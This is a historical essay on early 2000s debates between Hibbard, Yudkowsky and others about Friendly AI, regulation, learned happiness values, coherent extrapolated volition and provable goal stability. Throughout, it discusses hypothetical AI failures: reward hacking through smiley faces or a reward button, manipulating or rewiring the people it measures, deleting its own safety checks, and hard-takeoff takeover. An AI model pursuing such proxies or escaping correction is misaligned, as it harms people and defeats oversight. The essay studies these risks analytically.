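Leitl accused Yudkowsky of believing that extinction was inevitable unless he built a runaway AI himself. Yudkowsky replied that extinction was not inevitable, but that the only possible outcomes were a successful Singularity or extinction. His case for building an AI therefore depended on how dangerous the world would be without it. If humanity would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of being destroyed, an AI that fails half the time improves its prospects. If the chance is 5 percent, the AI has to be more than 95 percent reliable to make anyone safer. The mere possibility of a hard takeoff can justify research into making AI Friendly, but launching a seed AI requires the much stronger premise that disaster is likely if nobody does. Leitl himself saw value in the research, especially if it could produce a "waterproof argument".

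Finney told both men that they were assuming rapid progress for which there was little evidence. He said that Cyc was failing, that mainstream researchers had not endorsed Yudkowsky's plan, and that nanotechnology or biotechnology might become dangerous long before AI did. Another member, Rafal Smigrodzki, asked Leitl why he attacked the Friendly AI project so fiercely if he thought it too incompetent to get started. Leitl agreed that no current attempt was a threat, but said he was arguing against the ideas because they might inspire people with a better chance of succeeding.

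## Bill Hibbard's case for regulation and learned values, 2003–2006

Bill Hibbard wanted governments to let AI research go ahead but to settle by law what the machines would value, whereas Eugen Leitl wanted governments to hold AI back until people could upload themselves. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. He rejected rules like Asimov's because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving the machines emotions instead. Programmers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the recognizer into a more intelligent machine as its innate values, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished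 it. The machine would also learn to predict happiness, which would make it care about the future.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favor those that earn rewards. Hibbard expected voters to support a law requiring these values, just as they supported safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

### The critique of May 2003

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard argued his case on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) made four criticisms of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) and its design.

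Hibbard's main complaint was that the institute ignored politics. He argued that rich and powerful people would try to control the Singularity because it could destroy or extend their power. Individual researchers might have the decisive ideas and the best intentions, but wealthy organizations would hire them or buy their work, and governments might seize it. The most powerful AIs would therefore run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Companies did come to own the largest AI computers. Hibbard expected a corporation to give its AI the goal of profit, and a government to give its AI the goal of political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could make them choose other goals.

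The price difference matters to the older argument about hardware. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months, a desktop machine takes about thirty years to match one that costs a million times as much. Hibbard was thinking about those decades, while Yudkowsky feared what people would do once cheap computers were powerful enough.

Hibbard next complained that the institute's guidelines left their most important words undefined. The AI was supposed to judge whether its goals were "valid" or "good" and whether its programmers were "mistaken", but the guidelines gave no standard for deciding. A company could count a goal as good whenever it raised profits and still claim to have followed the guidelines.

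Hibbard also objected that only a superintelligence could work out what *Creating Friendly AI* meant by friendliness. The AI would have to know most people well enough to separate what all humans share from what varies by degree and from individual personality, then derive an altruistic morality from the shared part. Until it could do that, its programmers would choose what it learned from, as their employers directed.

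His last criticism was about the theory of intelligence. The institute's design relied on Bayesian reasoning, which means updating probabilities based on evidence. Hibbard thought a mind also needed sensory experience and reinforcement learning. He believed that reasoning had evolved to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which of many earlier actions earned a reward. For instance, a chess player who loses on the fortieth move has to find the blunder that caused the loss.

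Yudkowsky answered the next day, agreeing that the book was "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knew how to perform. He also agreed that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. He thought a young AI should not act in the real world at all, and if it had to, he would trust a programmer's judgment over its own. Hibbard pointed out that an AI could hardly learn what all humans share without access to large numbers of them. Access to people and keeping the AI from acting in the world conflict less than Hibbard suggested, since an AI can study records without being able to affect the people in them.

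Yudkowsky compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine and said that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard replied that he had never proposed non-Bayesian reasoning, only said that Bayesian reasoning was not enough. He had also said that this gap led the institute to put parts of intelligence into its theory of safety. For example, causal validity semantics required the AI to model how it came to exist, which in his view any sufficiently intelligent mind would do anyway.

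Durant Schoon, a subscriber, defended the institute's view that an AI needs to understand why its values are good, since values "carved in stone by a programmer" are easier to corrupt. Hibbard answered that values can be derived only from other values. He argued that an AI needs some basis for preferring one set of values to another, so the institute's AI would also have base values, which its designers had merely failed to specify. He made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's next proposal in 2005.

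Hibbard was right that an AI needs base values to start from, and Yudkowsky's new understanding of optimization pointed the same way. But this does not mean those values should be anything as simple as a measure of happiness. A designer can still want starting values that leave room for correction.

### The institute's case against regulation

Hibbard was attacking a position from the policy chapter of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky preferred to trust the able researchers he expected to lead the field, because he thought a committee would enforce whatever guidelines sounded most plausible to it. Everyone he had heard propose a mandatory safety feature wanted it to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", and he expected such people to see the AI's ability to revise its own goals as a loophole and close it.

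He conceded that a review board could do some good without understanding Friendliness better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, as long as it was more competent than at least one leading project. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the other projects. If it understood Friendliness better than only one project in ten, it might improve that one and damage the other nine.

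Yudkowsky also doubted that inspectors could check the right things. The Foresight Institute had proposed that self-copying nanotechnology should encrypt its blueprints, so that any copying error would turn them into gibberish. He thought an inspector could verify that fairly easily, and could verify with more difficulty that an AI treats its programmers' statements as evidence. But no inspector could tell whether the programmers had rationalized in making those statements. He compared a law requiring Friendly AI to one requiring modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts, because programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law with requirements that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI if followed.

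Few safety laws would pass that test. A building code cannot guarantee that a house will stand, but it prevents many collapses. Yudkowsky needed a guarantee because he thought a single failure would be final. His point about the board also depends on the board telling designers what to build. Regulators often require designers to prove that their designs are safe instead, and someone who could not design a reactor may still notice that nobody has tested the cooling system.

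Yudkowsky considered a ban on AI even less realistic. The computer scientist Bill Joy had written in 2000 that "we" must give up certain technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough for "we" to mean anything. He suggested that anyone hoping to halt progress in computing should first persuade the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. The institute preferred to choose which technology should come first and speed up its development. Each new supporter helps such an effort a little, while a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power.

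This left open how anyone would stop a project that ignored the institute's advice. Before the first Singularity Summit, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, who other than governments would enforce its design. The default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* came close to the first possibility.

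### Six assumptions

In his May 2003 reply, Yudkowsky said that Hibbard's politics depended on a very different picture of AI. He listed six assumptions behind it and rejected them all. Hibbard went through the list the next day.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term"; intelligence includes foreseeing long-term effects |
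| An AI's power depends on its computers, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organizations will get hold of them |
| There is no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and everyone's technology improves at about the same rate | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses how to train young AIs and how AIs evolve |
| Anyone can give an AI any morality, and doing so is easy | He never said it was easy |
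| Government workers can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe | Governments already regulate nuclear power; regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe |
| Officials can identify design choices that set the public's interests against the builders', and these conflicts matter more than the builders' greater skill | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for victory may kill many people |

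The assumption about takeoff matters most because it affects whether several of the others are reasonable. Officials can amend the rules after an accident in a soft takeoff, but before a hard one they can inspect only a design that its own makers may not fully understand. Yudkowsky came close to saying this himself. He was worried about AIs that "go FOOM", his slang for a hard takeoff, and wrote that he might regard a program as a matter of ordinary politics if it had large social effects but could not improve itself rapidly.

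He also argued that people had no reason to fight over an AI's values. Most people who ended the world would do it by accident, he thought, and anyone who believed the main question was who gave the AI its orders would not understand AI well enough to make it obey. People who fought over its values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did know how to give an AI chosen values could just as well give it values that represented all of humanity.

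But Hibbard's concern was with what the owners would want to do, not what they would be able to do. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering such an art would use it for something "so small and mean". He had recently given up the idea that intelligence makes a machine good, yet he was relying on a similar assumption about people. His argument was stronger while nobody knew how to control an AI's goals, but once somebody learns how, the question of who chooses them becomes urgent.

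### How long the public would have

On 23 May, Ben Goertzel wrote on SL4 that the key point in the discussion was the speed of takeoff. Some members thought a radical insight in AI design might well lead to a hard takeoff. Others expected a soft takeoff, which would leave room for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring the safeguards available in a soft takeoff, while much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

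Hibbard accepted the diagnosis and gave his own forecast three days later. He used "the singularity" to mean the time when intelligence would rise very quickly to very high levels. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the singularity would follow years or even decades after them.

Hibbard expected the first delay to come from what he called the grounding problem. A machine cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He saw no research at the time making real progress on this, and thought it would take much faster computers. The second delay would come from learning, since people need decades of experience before they use their intelligence wisely. A superintelligent machine might learn faster, but Hibbard thought it might also need far more experience, just as higher animals generally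 take longer to mature than lower ones.

The argument about learning is strongest for the kind of machine Hibbard wanted. To observe whether a choice leaves someone satisfied twenty years later, a machine has to wait twenty years or rely on records of other lives. But an AI can become powerful without that knowledge. Designing a better chip or breaking into a network gives quick results, and many copies of a program can practice at once. If the machine gains technical skill quickly but learns about human happiness slowly, it will become dangerous before it understands what makes people happy.

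Hibbard agreed that regulation would be too late if the singularity came before the public could react. But he expected there to be time, because surprising machines would frighten voters, who would push politicians to act. He did not want regulation immediately, because he thought it would do more harm than good while researchers had nothing close to real intelligence.

Hibbard also didn't think regulation would let outlaws win the race. They would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could fund a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The American defense budget alone was $400 billion a year. When AIs became too complex for humans to inspect, AIs already known to be safe could design and check the others. Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at "close to 1.0", but he did not derive the figure, and his argument depended heavily on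 it. If the probability were 30 percent, for example, the harm that bad rules might do would matter much more.

### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard said he had no experience of law or regulation, but he produced a draft within three days.

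Hibbard's proposed rule covered any machine that could perform at least *N* operations a second and that learned, meaning its responses to inputs changed over time. He guessed that *N* might be about 10¹⁵. The machine's only initial reinforcement value had to be human happiness, which it would measure with an algorithm that experts in human behavior had trained on faces, voices and body language. Most weather models would be exempt because they don't learn, and harmless learning programs could apply for exemptions.

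Hibbard proposed enforcing the rule by allowing only a government project to build learning machines above the limit. As a milder alternative, private projects could get licenses if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced those inspectors that the design complied. Treaties would ban military use of such machines and create an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

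Hibbard hoped to catch illegal projects through their hardware. Few factories make chips, so manufacturers could build a check into every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N* (10¹² or 10¹¹ operations a second). Chips working closely together in a large enough group would shut down unless they had an inspection certificate. Police could also recruit informers, since a big project needs many experts and people quarrel.

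The limit was a weak point because human-level AI might run well below it. Yudkowsky had estimated that such an AI needed only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hundredth to a tenth of the limit. Hibbard thought the first machine intelligence would almost certainly appear in a facility like one that then ran at 4 × 10¹³, a twenty-fifth of the limit. He wanted the limit to exclude machines significantly more intelligent than people, so he may have meant to leave human-level ones alone. That makes sense if they need more hardware to improve, because they would then cross the limit and be inspected. But a seed AI that improves by rewriting its code may never cross it. Hibbard included a similar possibility among his "wild cards", which was that Novamente, Goertzel's AI project at the time, might reach human level on 10¹¹ operations a second, a ten-thousandth of the limit.

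Yudkowsky's reply criticized the value that the rule required. He wrote that an AI could satisfy it with "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work properly as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins or expected to lose the fight. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, which he wasn't, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture as "invariably fatal". This comes close to meeting his own challenge, because it names a specific rule that he thought would make people safer, though he didn't say how anyone would enforce it. Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

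By now they were also arguing about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that "There is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins said that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard thought such remarks showed contempt for the public, and they reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that, historically, when movements claiming to serve humanity despised ordinary people, their victories ended in misery.

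Yudkowsky's claim was about competence, and voting cannot determine whether a design will work. Hibbard's point about consent still holds, because people may have a right to refuse a risk even if they cannot assess the engineering.

### Smiles and smiley faces

The mannequin example reappeared in 2006, with smiley faces instead of mannequins, in a chapter Yudkowsky had drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom was helping to edit. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether an AI with such values would end up covering the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because they made the AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

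Yudkowsky answered with a story about an army neural network, a program that learns from examples through many simple connected units. In the longer version he told in *Magical Categories* in 2008, researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It sorted 100 new photographs correctly but did no better than chance in the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky had never found an original source and said the story might not be true. He used it to illustrate how a system can learn a rule that fits every example but differs from the one its trainers had in mind.

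He distinguished between telling two things apart and putting them in the right category. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a smiling person, because the two images contain different data, but that data doesn't determine whether the smiley should count as a smile. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked positive, and some frowns, cats and boats, marked negative. One rule counts only human smiles as positive, while another also counts molecular smiley faces. Both rules fit the examples, because the AI never saw a molecular smiley face during training.

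The number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. Even with only four pixels, there are 16 possible pictures and 65,536 ways to sort them. If a trainer labels ten of those pictures, the other six could each go in either group, so 2⁶ or 64 rules still fit the labels. Which of these rules the AI learns depends on how it generalizes.

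Hibbard replied that people face the same problem and still agree about most categories. He argued that if an AI is rewarded for agreeing with people about categories, a sufficiently intelligent one will learn to sort things as they do. Since hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being, such an AI would not classify it as one. He also objected that Yudkowsky kept treating reinforcement learning as one primitive kind of neural network. Hibbard used the term for a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means and that many algorithms, including undiscovered ones, could fit.

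His answer doesn't solve the problem with the 2001 design, in which programmers finish the recognizer on simple machines and then keep it fixed. The superintelligence may later understand what people mean by a smile, but its rewards still come from the old recognizer. If that recognizer gives a high score to a molecular smiley face, the AI has a reason to make more of them, whatever it knows about human opinion. Hibbard's two assumptions are then compatible, because one is about what the AI knows and the other is about what it is rewarded for.

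Hibbard had changed the design in a 2004 paper, which proposed two sets of learning processes. One would keep relearning how to recognize humans and their happiness, and its reward would be agreement from the people it currently recognized. The other would learn how to act, and its reward would be those people's happiness. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he rejected hard-wired recognition and asked him to criticize the newer version. Yudkowsky offered a footnote but saw no relevant difference between the two designs. In *Magical Categories* he predicted that the newer AI would mass-produce whatever it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

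People can correct a recognizer that keeps learning, at least while it still recognizes them and they can still object. But continued learning also gives the AI a new way to earn rewards, by influencing the people whose agreement trains it.

Hibbard also recognized that an AI maximizing average happiness could raise the average by killing unhappy people. If three people score 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, their average is 6, but it rises to 7.5 if the third dies and is left out of the calculation. Hibbard proposed counting dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the third would score 0 and the average would fall to 5. He also wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness, so that the AI would concentrate on people who needed help. Yudkowsky compared these repairs to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. In the same exchange, he said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal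 in his own earlier work, *Creating Friendly AI*, that he still considered correct.

### Hibbard's error

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concluded that his proposal would also fail because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. By then he was asking it to value "long-term life satisfaction" instead of momentary smiles, but the problem remained. For example, an AI that maximizes average satisfaction would choose a change to the brain that makes everyone report a sincere and lasting 10 out of 10 over better medicine, work and friendships that raise the average from 6 to 8.

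Hibbard credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and said his new paper replaced the old idea. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, and called it moot.

Hibbard's admission concerns a different failure from the smiley faces. An AI that recognizes human satisfaction perfectly may still go wrong, because it can change the people it is measuring. Yudkowsky had described this danger in *Creating Friendly AI*, and he raised it against Hibbard in 2008. He wrote that even if an AI learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile, it would one day have the power to wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them.

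Earlier in 2012, Hibbard had debated these questions with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2012), Hibbard argues that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agrees but answers that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard is more worried that an AI would learn the values of its wealthy and powerful owners, and dominate everyone else on their behalf, than that it would fail to learn human values. Muehlhauser shares the worry about owners and is unsure which problem is harder. Hibbard says that his ranking of the dangers comes from intuition and that he has no proof of a solution to the technical problem.

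## Coherent extrapolated volition and the demand for proof, 2004–2009

Hibbard complained in 2003 that the Singularity Institute had never explained what made a goal good or valid. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) answered that the standard should come from what people would want under better conditions. *Creating Friendly AI* had described a collection of design features, but he now wanted the AI to have one well-defined target that stayed the same however often it rewrote itself. Over the next few years, he came to want a mathematical proof that the target would stay the same.

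He expected the essay to stay current until late June. It was out of date after two days, and he published it with the old passages still in place.

### Three problems

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems:

1. Keeping an "abstract invariant" in an AI that modifies itself.
2. Choosing something good for the AI to do.
3. Designing a framework for the invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

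An invariant is a property that stays the same while other things change. If a chess program keeps rewriting its search methods but still looks for winning positions, its aim of winning is an invariant. Yudkowsky thought the third problem was the hardest and the second was of middling difficulty. He called the first "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", although MIRI was still working on it a decade later.

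Programmers can choose a good goal and still build an AI that has a different one. For example, programmers who want an AI to please its users might give it a reward button for satisfied users to press. The AI may instead pursue the number that the button increases, and it could fill the solar system with hardware for storing ever larger numbers. If the programmers had solved only the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable when it rewrites itself, the AI would keep pursuing that number through every later rewrite.

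Yudkowsky thought people spent too much time arguing about what the AI should do because they enjoyed it. He announced that members of his SL4 list would have to donate to the institute before speculating about what his AI would decide. The price was $10 for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

### What humanity would want

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. An AI would extrapolate Fred's volition by modeling his mind and predicting what he would want under better conditions.

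Yudkowsky named four such conditions: people would know more, think faster, be more like the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together". To illustrate the third, he imagined a man named Fred who decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI finds that Fred is acting from hatred, which Fred believes never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so the murder isn't part of his volition. The fourth condition requires the AI to model how people influence each other, since nobody forms their values alone.

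Yudkowsky preferred this method to a list of moral principles because any list would leave something out. He pictured human values as a sum of components, *U*₁ to *U*₂₄₅. Even if ten written principles roughly captured the first ten components, the AI would ignore the other 235 and might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom.

He used three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone wants a banana only while he doesn't have one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

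*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people whose volitions have little spread or muddle, without strong opposition from others. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He gave no formula, but a simple weighting with invented numbers can show how spread alone might produce this result.

Suppose 100 villagers are deciding whether to drain a marsh. Sixty mildly favor it, ten strongly oppose it and thirty don't care. The AI predicts what each would want after learning more. For the sixty, the prediction has a lot of spread: each has a 60 percent chance of still favoring the plan and a 40 percent chance of turning against it. Each of the ten has a 98 percent chance of opposing it and a 2 percent chance of favoring it. If a strong wish counts five times as much as a mild one, the totals are

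for: 60 × 1 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 12

against: 10 × 5 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 48.

The villagers would have voted 60 to 10 to drain the marsh, but here the opponents win by 48 to 12. Now suppose the opponents object only because they mistakenly believe the marsh feeds their wells. Once the AI corrects for this mistake, their opposition disappears and a weak preference of 12 in favor remains. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement for making something happen than for preventing it, so it would probably leave the marsh alone and let the villagers decide.

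The result depends on the weights, and the villagers have no neutral way to choose them. Yudkowsky hoped the AI could eventually use humanity's extrapolated volition to choose the rules, but it would already need some rules to work out what that volition is.

Yudkowsky expected many disagreements to shrink as people learned more, and he thought that altruistic wishes would add up while hostile ones canceled out. But he admitted that only 20 percent of people might turn out to be kind. He called it "a real possibility" that the other 80 percent would then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to have programmers block this outcome in advance, because by fixing the outcome they would be taking over the world themselves.

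### A first draft and an off switch

Yudkowsky called the extrapolation an *initial dynamic*, meaning a process that starts things off and may then replace itself. Its main purpose was to determine what kind of AI or constitution humanity wanted. If people would not want their volitions extrapolated, the AI was supposed to shut down. When there was too much spread and muddle, a young AI was supposed to leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

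Yudkowsky wanted coherent extrapolated volition to be a process that even his enemies could accept. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American building a superintelligence. They could usefully tell him to consult all of humanity and allow for his own mistakes, but not to obey the Qur'an. Yudkowsky tried to follow the same advice.

Christian Rovner, a member of the list, was uncomfortable with an AI that might let a majority coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that a collective process could choose to give everyone individual control, but a process that began with individual control could never revise the rules between individuals. He also worried about babies, who at six months might not wish to grow up. Samantha Atkins asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would give people breathing space to do so.

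As a final check, the programmers might appoint a *Last Judge* to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. They could turn the AI off but not steer it. Yudkowsky would have allowed them about three attempts with different starting rules. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, so their preferences would have little effect on the result.

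The Last Judge would have trouble telling moral progress from a bug. Yudkowsky pointed out that people from 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying, including things that most people now consider progress. An outcome that shocks the judge could therefore be either. The AI might be able to explain which it is, but the judge is there because nobody yet knows whether to trust the AI.

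### Hibbard's second critique

Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005) welcomed the removal of the undefined words he had criticized two years earlier. He still thought the institute was wrong to ignore politics. He considered it unlikely to build true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the American Defense Department and the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they published. He said this had happened to George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

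Hibbard also noticed that if the AI found no coherent volition and safely shut down as planned, other groups could still build dangerous AIs by other methods. He thought the AI was likely to fail in this way, because it would be predicting a range of possible futures and a single volition might not fit them all. Yudkowsky had thought that, for emergency measures, it might be enough for the AI to be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree. Accepting less than full agreement makes a shutdown less likely, but it doesn't reduce the danger from rival projects.

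Hibbard also asked what would motivate the AI before it was intelligent enough to work out what humanity wanted. He understood the institute to mean that a "really powerful optimization process" without consciousness would need no values at this stage. As in 2003, he doubted that this could work without reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky's essay left out the technical side, so it didn't explain how to keep the AI safe while it grew, which is when a hard takeoff would happen.

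Hibbard argued that prediction is part of any intelligence and does not belong in a theory of friendliness. He thought that, without prediction, Yudkowsky's proposal was much like his own plan to add up people's long-term happiness. But predicting how happy a person will be is different from predicting what they would approve of if they knew more. For example, a person might reject a drug that would make them perfectly content. Hibbard had a stronger case for wanting the AI to keep interacting with people, though he was wrong to think that Yudkowsky planned to compute one final answer. Yudkowsky expected people to vote directly once they had grown wise enough.

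His last objection was to a plan he had seen on SL4 to build an AI with a mathematical proof that its main goal would never change. Like Leitl, he pointed to Gödel, whose theorem shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful mathematical system leaves some true statements unproved. He added an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than a human. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, but he dealt with a similar objection the following year.

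### Proof and computer chips

An AI design is *provably Friendly* if a proof shows, under stated assumptions, that its goals will survive self-modification. Yudkowsky saw little use for proof in 2001. By 2004, he contrasted directed evolution, which keeps no fixed target, with "deductive" self-improvement, in which each step preserves the target with nearly 100 percent probability. This idea became a plan for a proof in the SL4 messages that Hibbard criticized.

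Yudkowsky (2006) explained the idea to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. People often told him that Friendly AI was impossible because an AI could rewrite its code and remove any constraint. He answered that being able to change your goals does not give you a reason to, and gave the example that he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. But an AI that wants to keep its goals might still change them by mistake, and he looked to chip design for a way to prevent this.

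Engineers cannot patch a faulty chip, so they try to prove beforehand that the design is correct. For a chip with 155 million transistors, a person chooses the intermediate results to aim for, one program works out the detailed steps, and a simpler program checks them. Because the checker examines every step, a proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might do all of this itself when it changed its own code, combining a person's ability to invent a large design with a machine's ability to check it.

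The chapter also answers the objection from Gödel, and the same answer applies to Leitl's version. Engineers need proofs only about designs they have chosen because they understand them. Penrose's argument doesn't rule out the plan either, because using a logical system to verify a machine doesn't force the machine to think in that system.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) later described the guarantee they wanted more exactly in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They hoped to prove what an AI would try to do, including how it would rewrite itself, without proving that it would succeed. Similarly, nobody can tell from Deep Blue's code that it will beat Kasparov, but inspecting the code might show that the program searches for winning positions and not for losing ones.

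Such a proof would protect against what Yudkowsky called *technical failure*, in which code doesn't do what its makers think it does, but not against *philosophical failure*, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. His example of the second was idealists who program an AI to impose communism. Because they have given it a means rather than the end it was supposed to serve, it cannot reconsider if communism makes people miserable. A proof that its goal will never change would then make their mistake permanent.

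Yudkowsky wanted so much certainty in advance mainly because takeoff might be sudden. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died out. The doubling was slow enough to control only because a small share of the neutrons came out about ten seconds late. If the reaction could have sustained itself without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

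Fermi's reactor is a real example of the threshold in Yudkowsky's 1998 argument about bottlenecks. But early in a reactor's growth, each fission causes nearly the same number of further fissions as the last, which may not be true of an AI's improvements. Fermi also used theory to predict that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of graphite and uranium, whereas nobody could calculate where an AI's threshold lay.

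Yudkowsky concluded, as he had in 2001, that designers must not rely on being able to watch or overpower the AI. In a soft takeoff, the designers could manage with evidence weaker than a proof.

### A thousand rewrites

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI might make a million changes to its code, one after another, and could not afford a catastrophic error in any of them. Even a very reliable process becomes unreliable if an AI repeats it often enough. If each rewrite has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is

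0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent.

After a million rewrites, the chance of survival is effectively zero. For a 99 percent chance of surviving that many, the risk at each rewrite must be no more than about one in 100 million. Ordinary testing can hardly show such reliability, because it would take hundreds of millions of trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so a successful rewrite is no evidence that the next one will succeed. It also assumes that nobody repairs a failure. But real failures may share a cause. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the AI's method of checking is flawed, and that otherwise it never makes a mistake. Then its goals have a 99.9 percent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites or a million. An AI might also get better at checking as it improves. If its risk of error starts at 0.1 percent and halves with each rewrite,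 the total risk never exceeds 0.2 percent.

A formal proof is valuable here because it can replace the separate risks of many rewrites with a few shared ones. If the same checker approves every rewrite, the AI's safety depends mainly on whether the checker works, the hardware does what the proof assumes and the programmers wrote down the right property. People can examine those assumptions carefully before the AI makes its first rewrite.

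### Löb's theorem

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to solving the problem that Yudkowsky had called relatively straightforward. Their paper was about agents that build successors sharing their goals, which they called "tiling" agents because the pattern repeats like identical tiles on a floor.

A hypothetical AI, A, acts only when it can prove in a logical system *T* that the action is safe. Its task is to build a more capable successor, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same system. A cannot check B's future proofs one by one, since B will face situations that A hasn't considered. It needs a general argument: B will act only if *T* proves the action safe, and whatever *T* proves is true, so B's actions will be safe.

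The trouble is that A would have to use *T* to prove that *T* is trustworthy. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 what happens if a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic tries this. Write □*p* for "*T* proves *p*". Löb's theorem is

□(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*.

If a proof system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *p*, then *p* is true", then *T* can prove *p*. Let *p* be the false statement that deleting the AI's safety checks is harmless. If *T* could prove that any proof it gave of *p* was reliable, it could also prove *p*, and the AI would be free to delete the checks. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove the statement itself.

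If *p* is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem yields Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Hibbard's 2005 argument had therefore come close to a real problem without identifying it. A cannot prove by this argument that B is safe, but that doesn't mean B is dangerous or that its goals will change.

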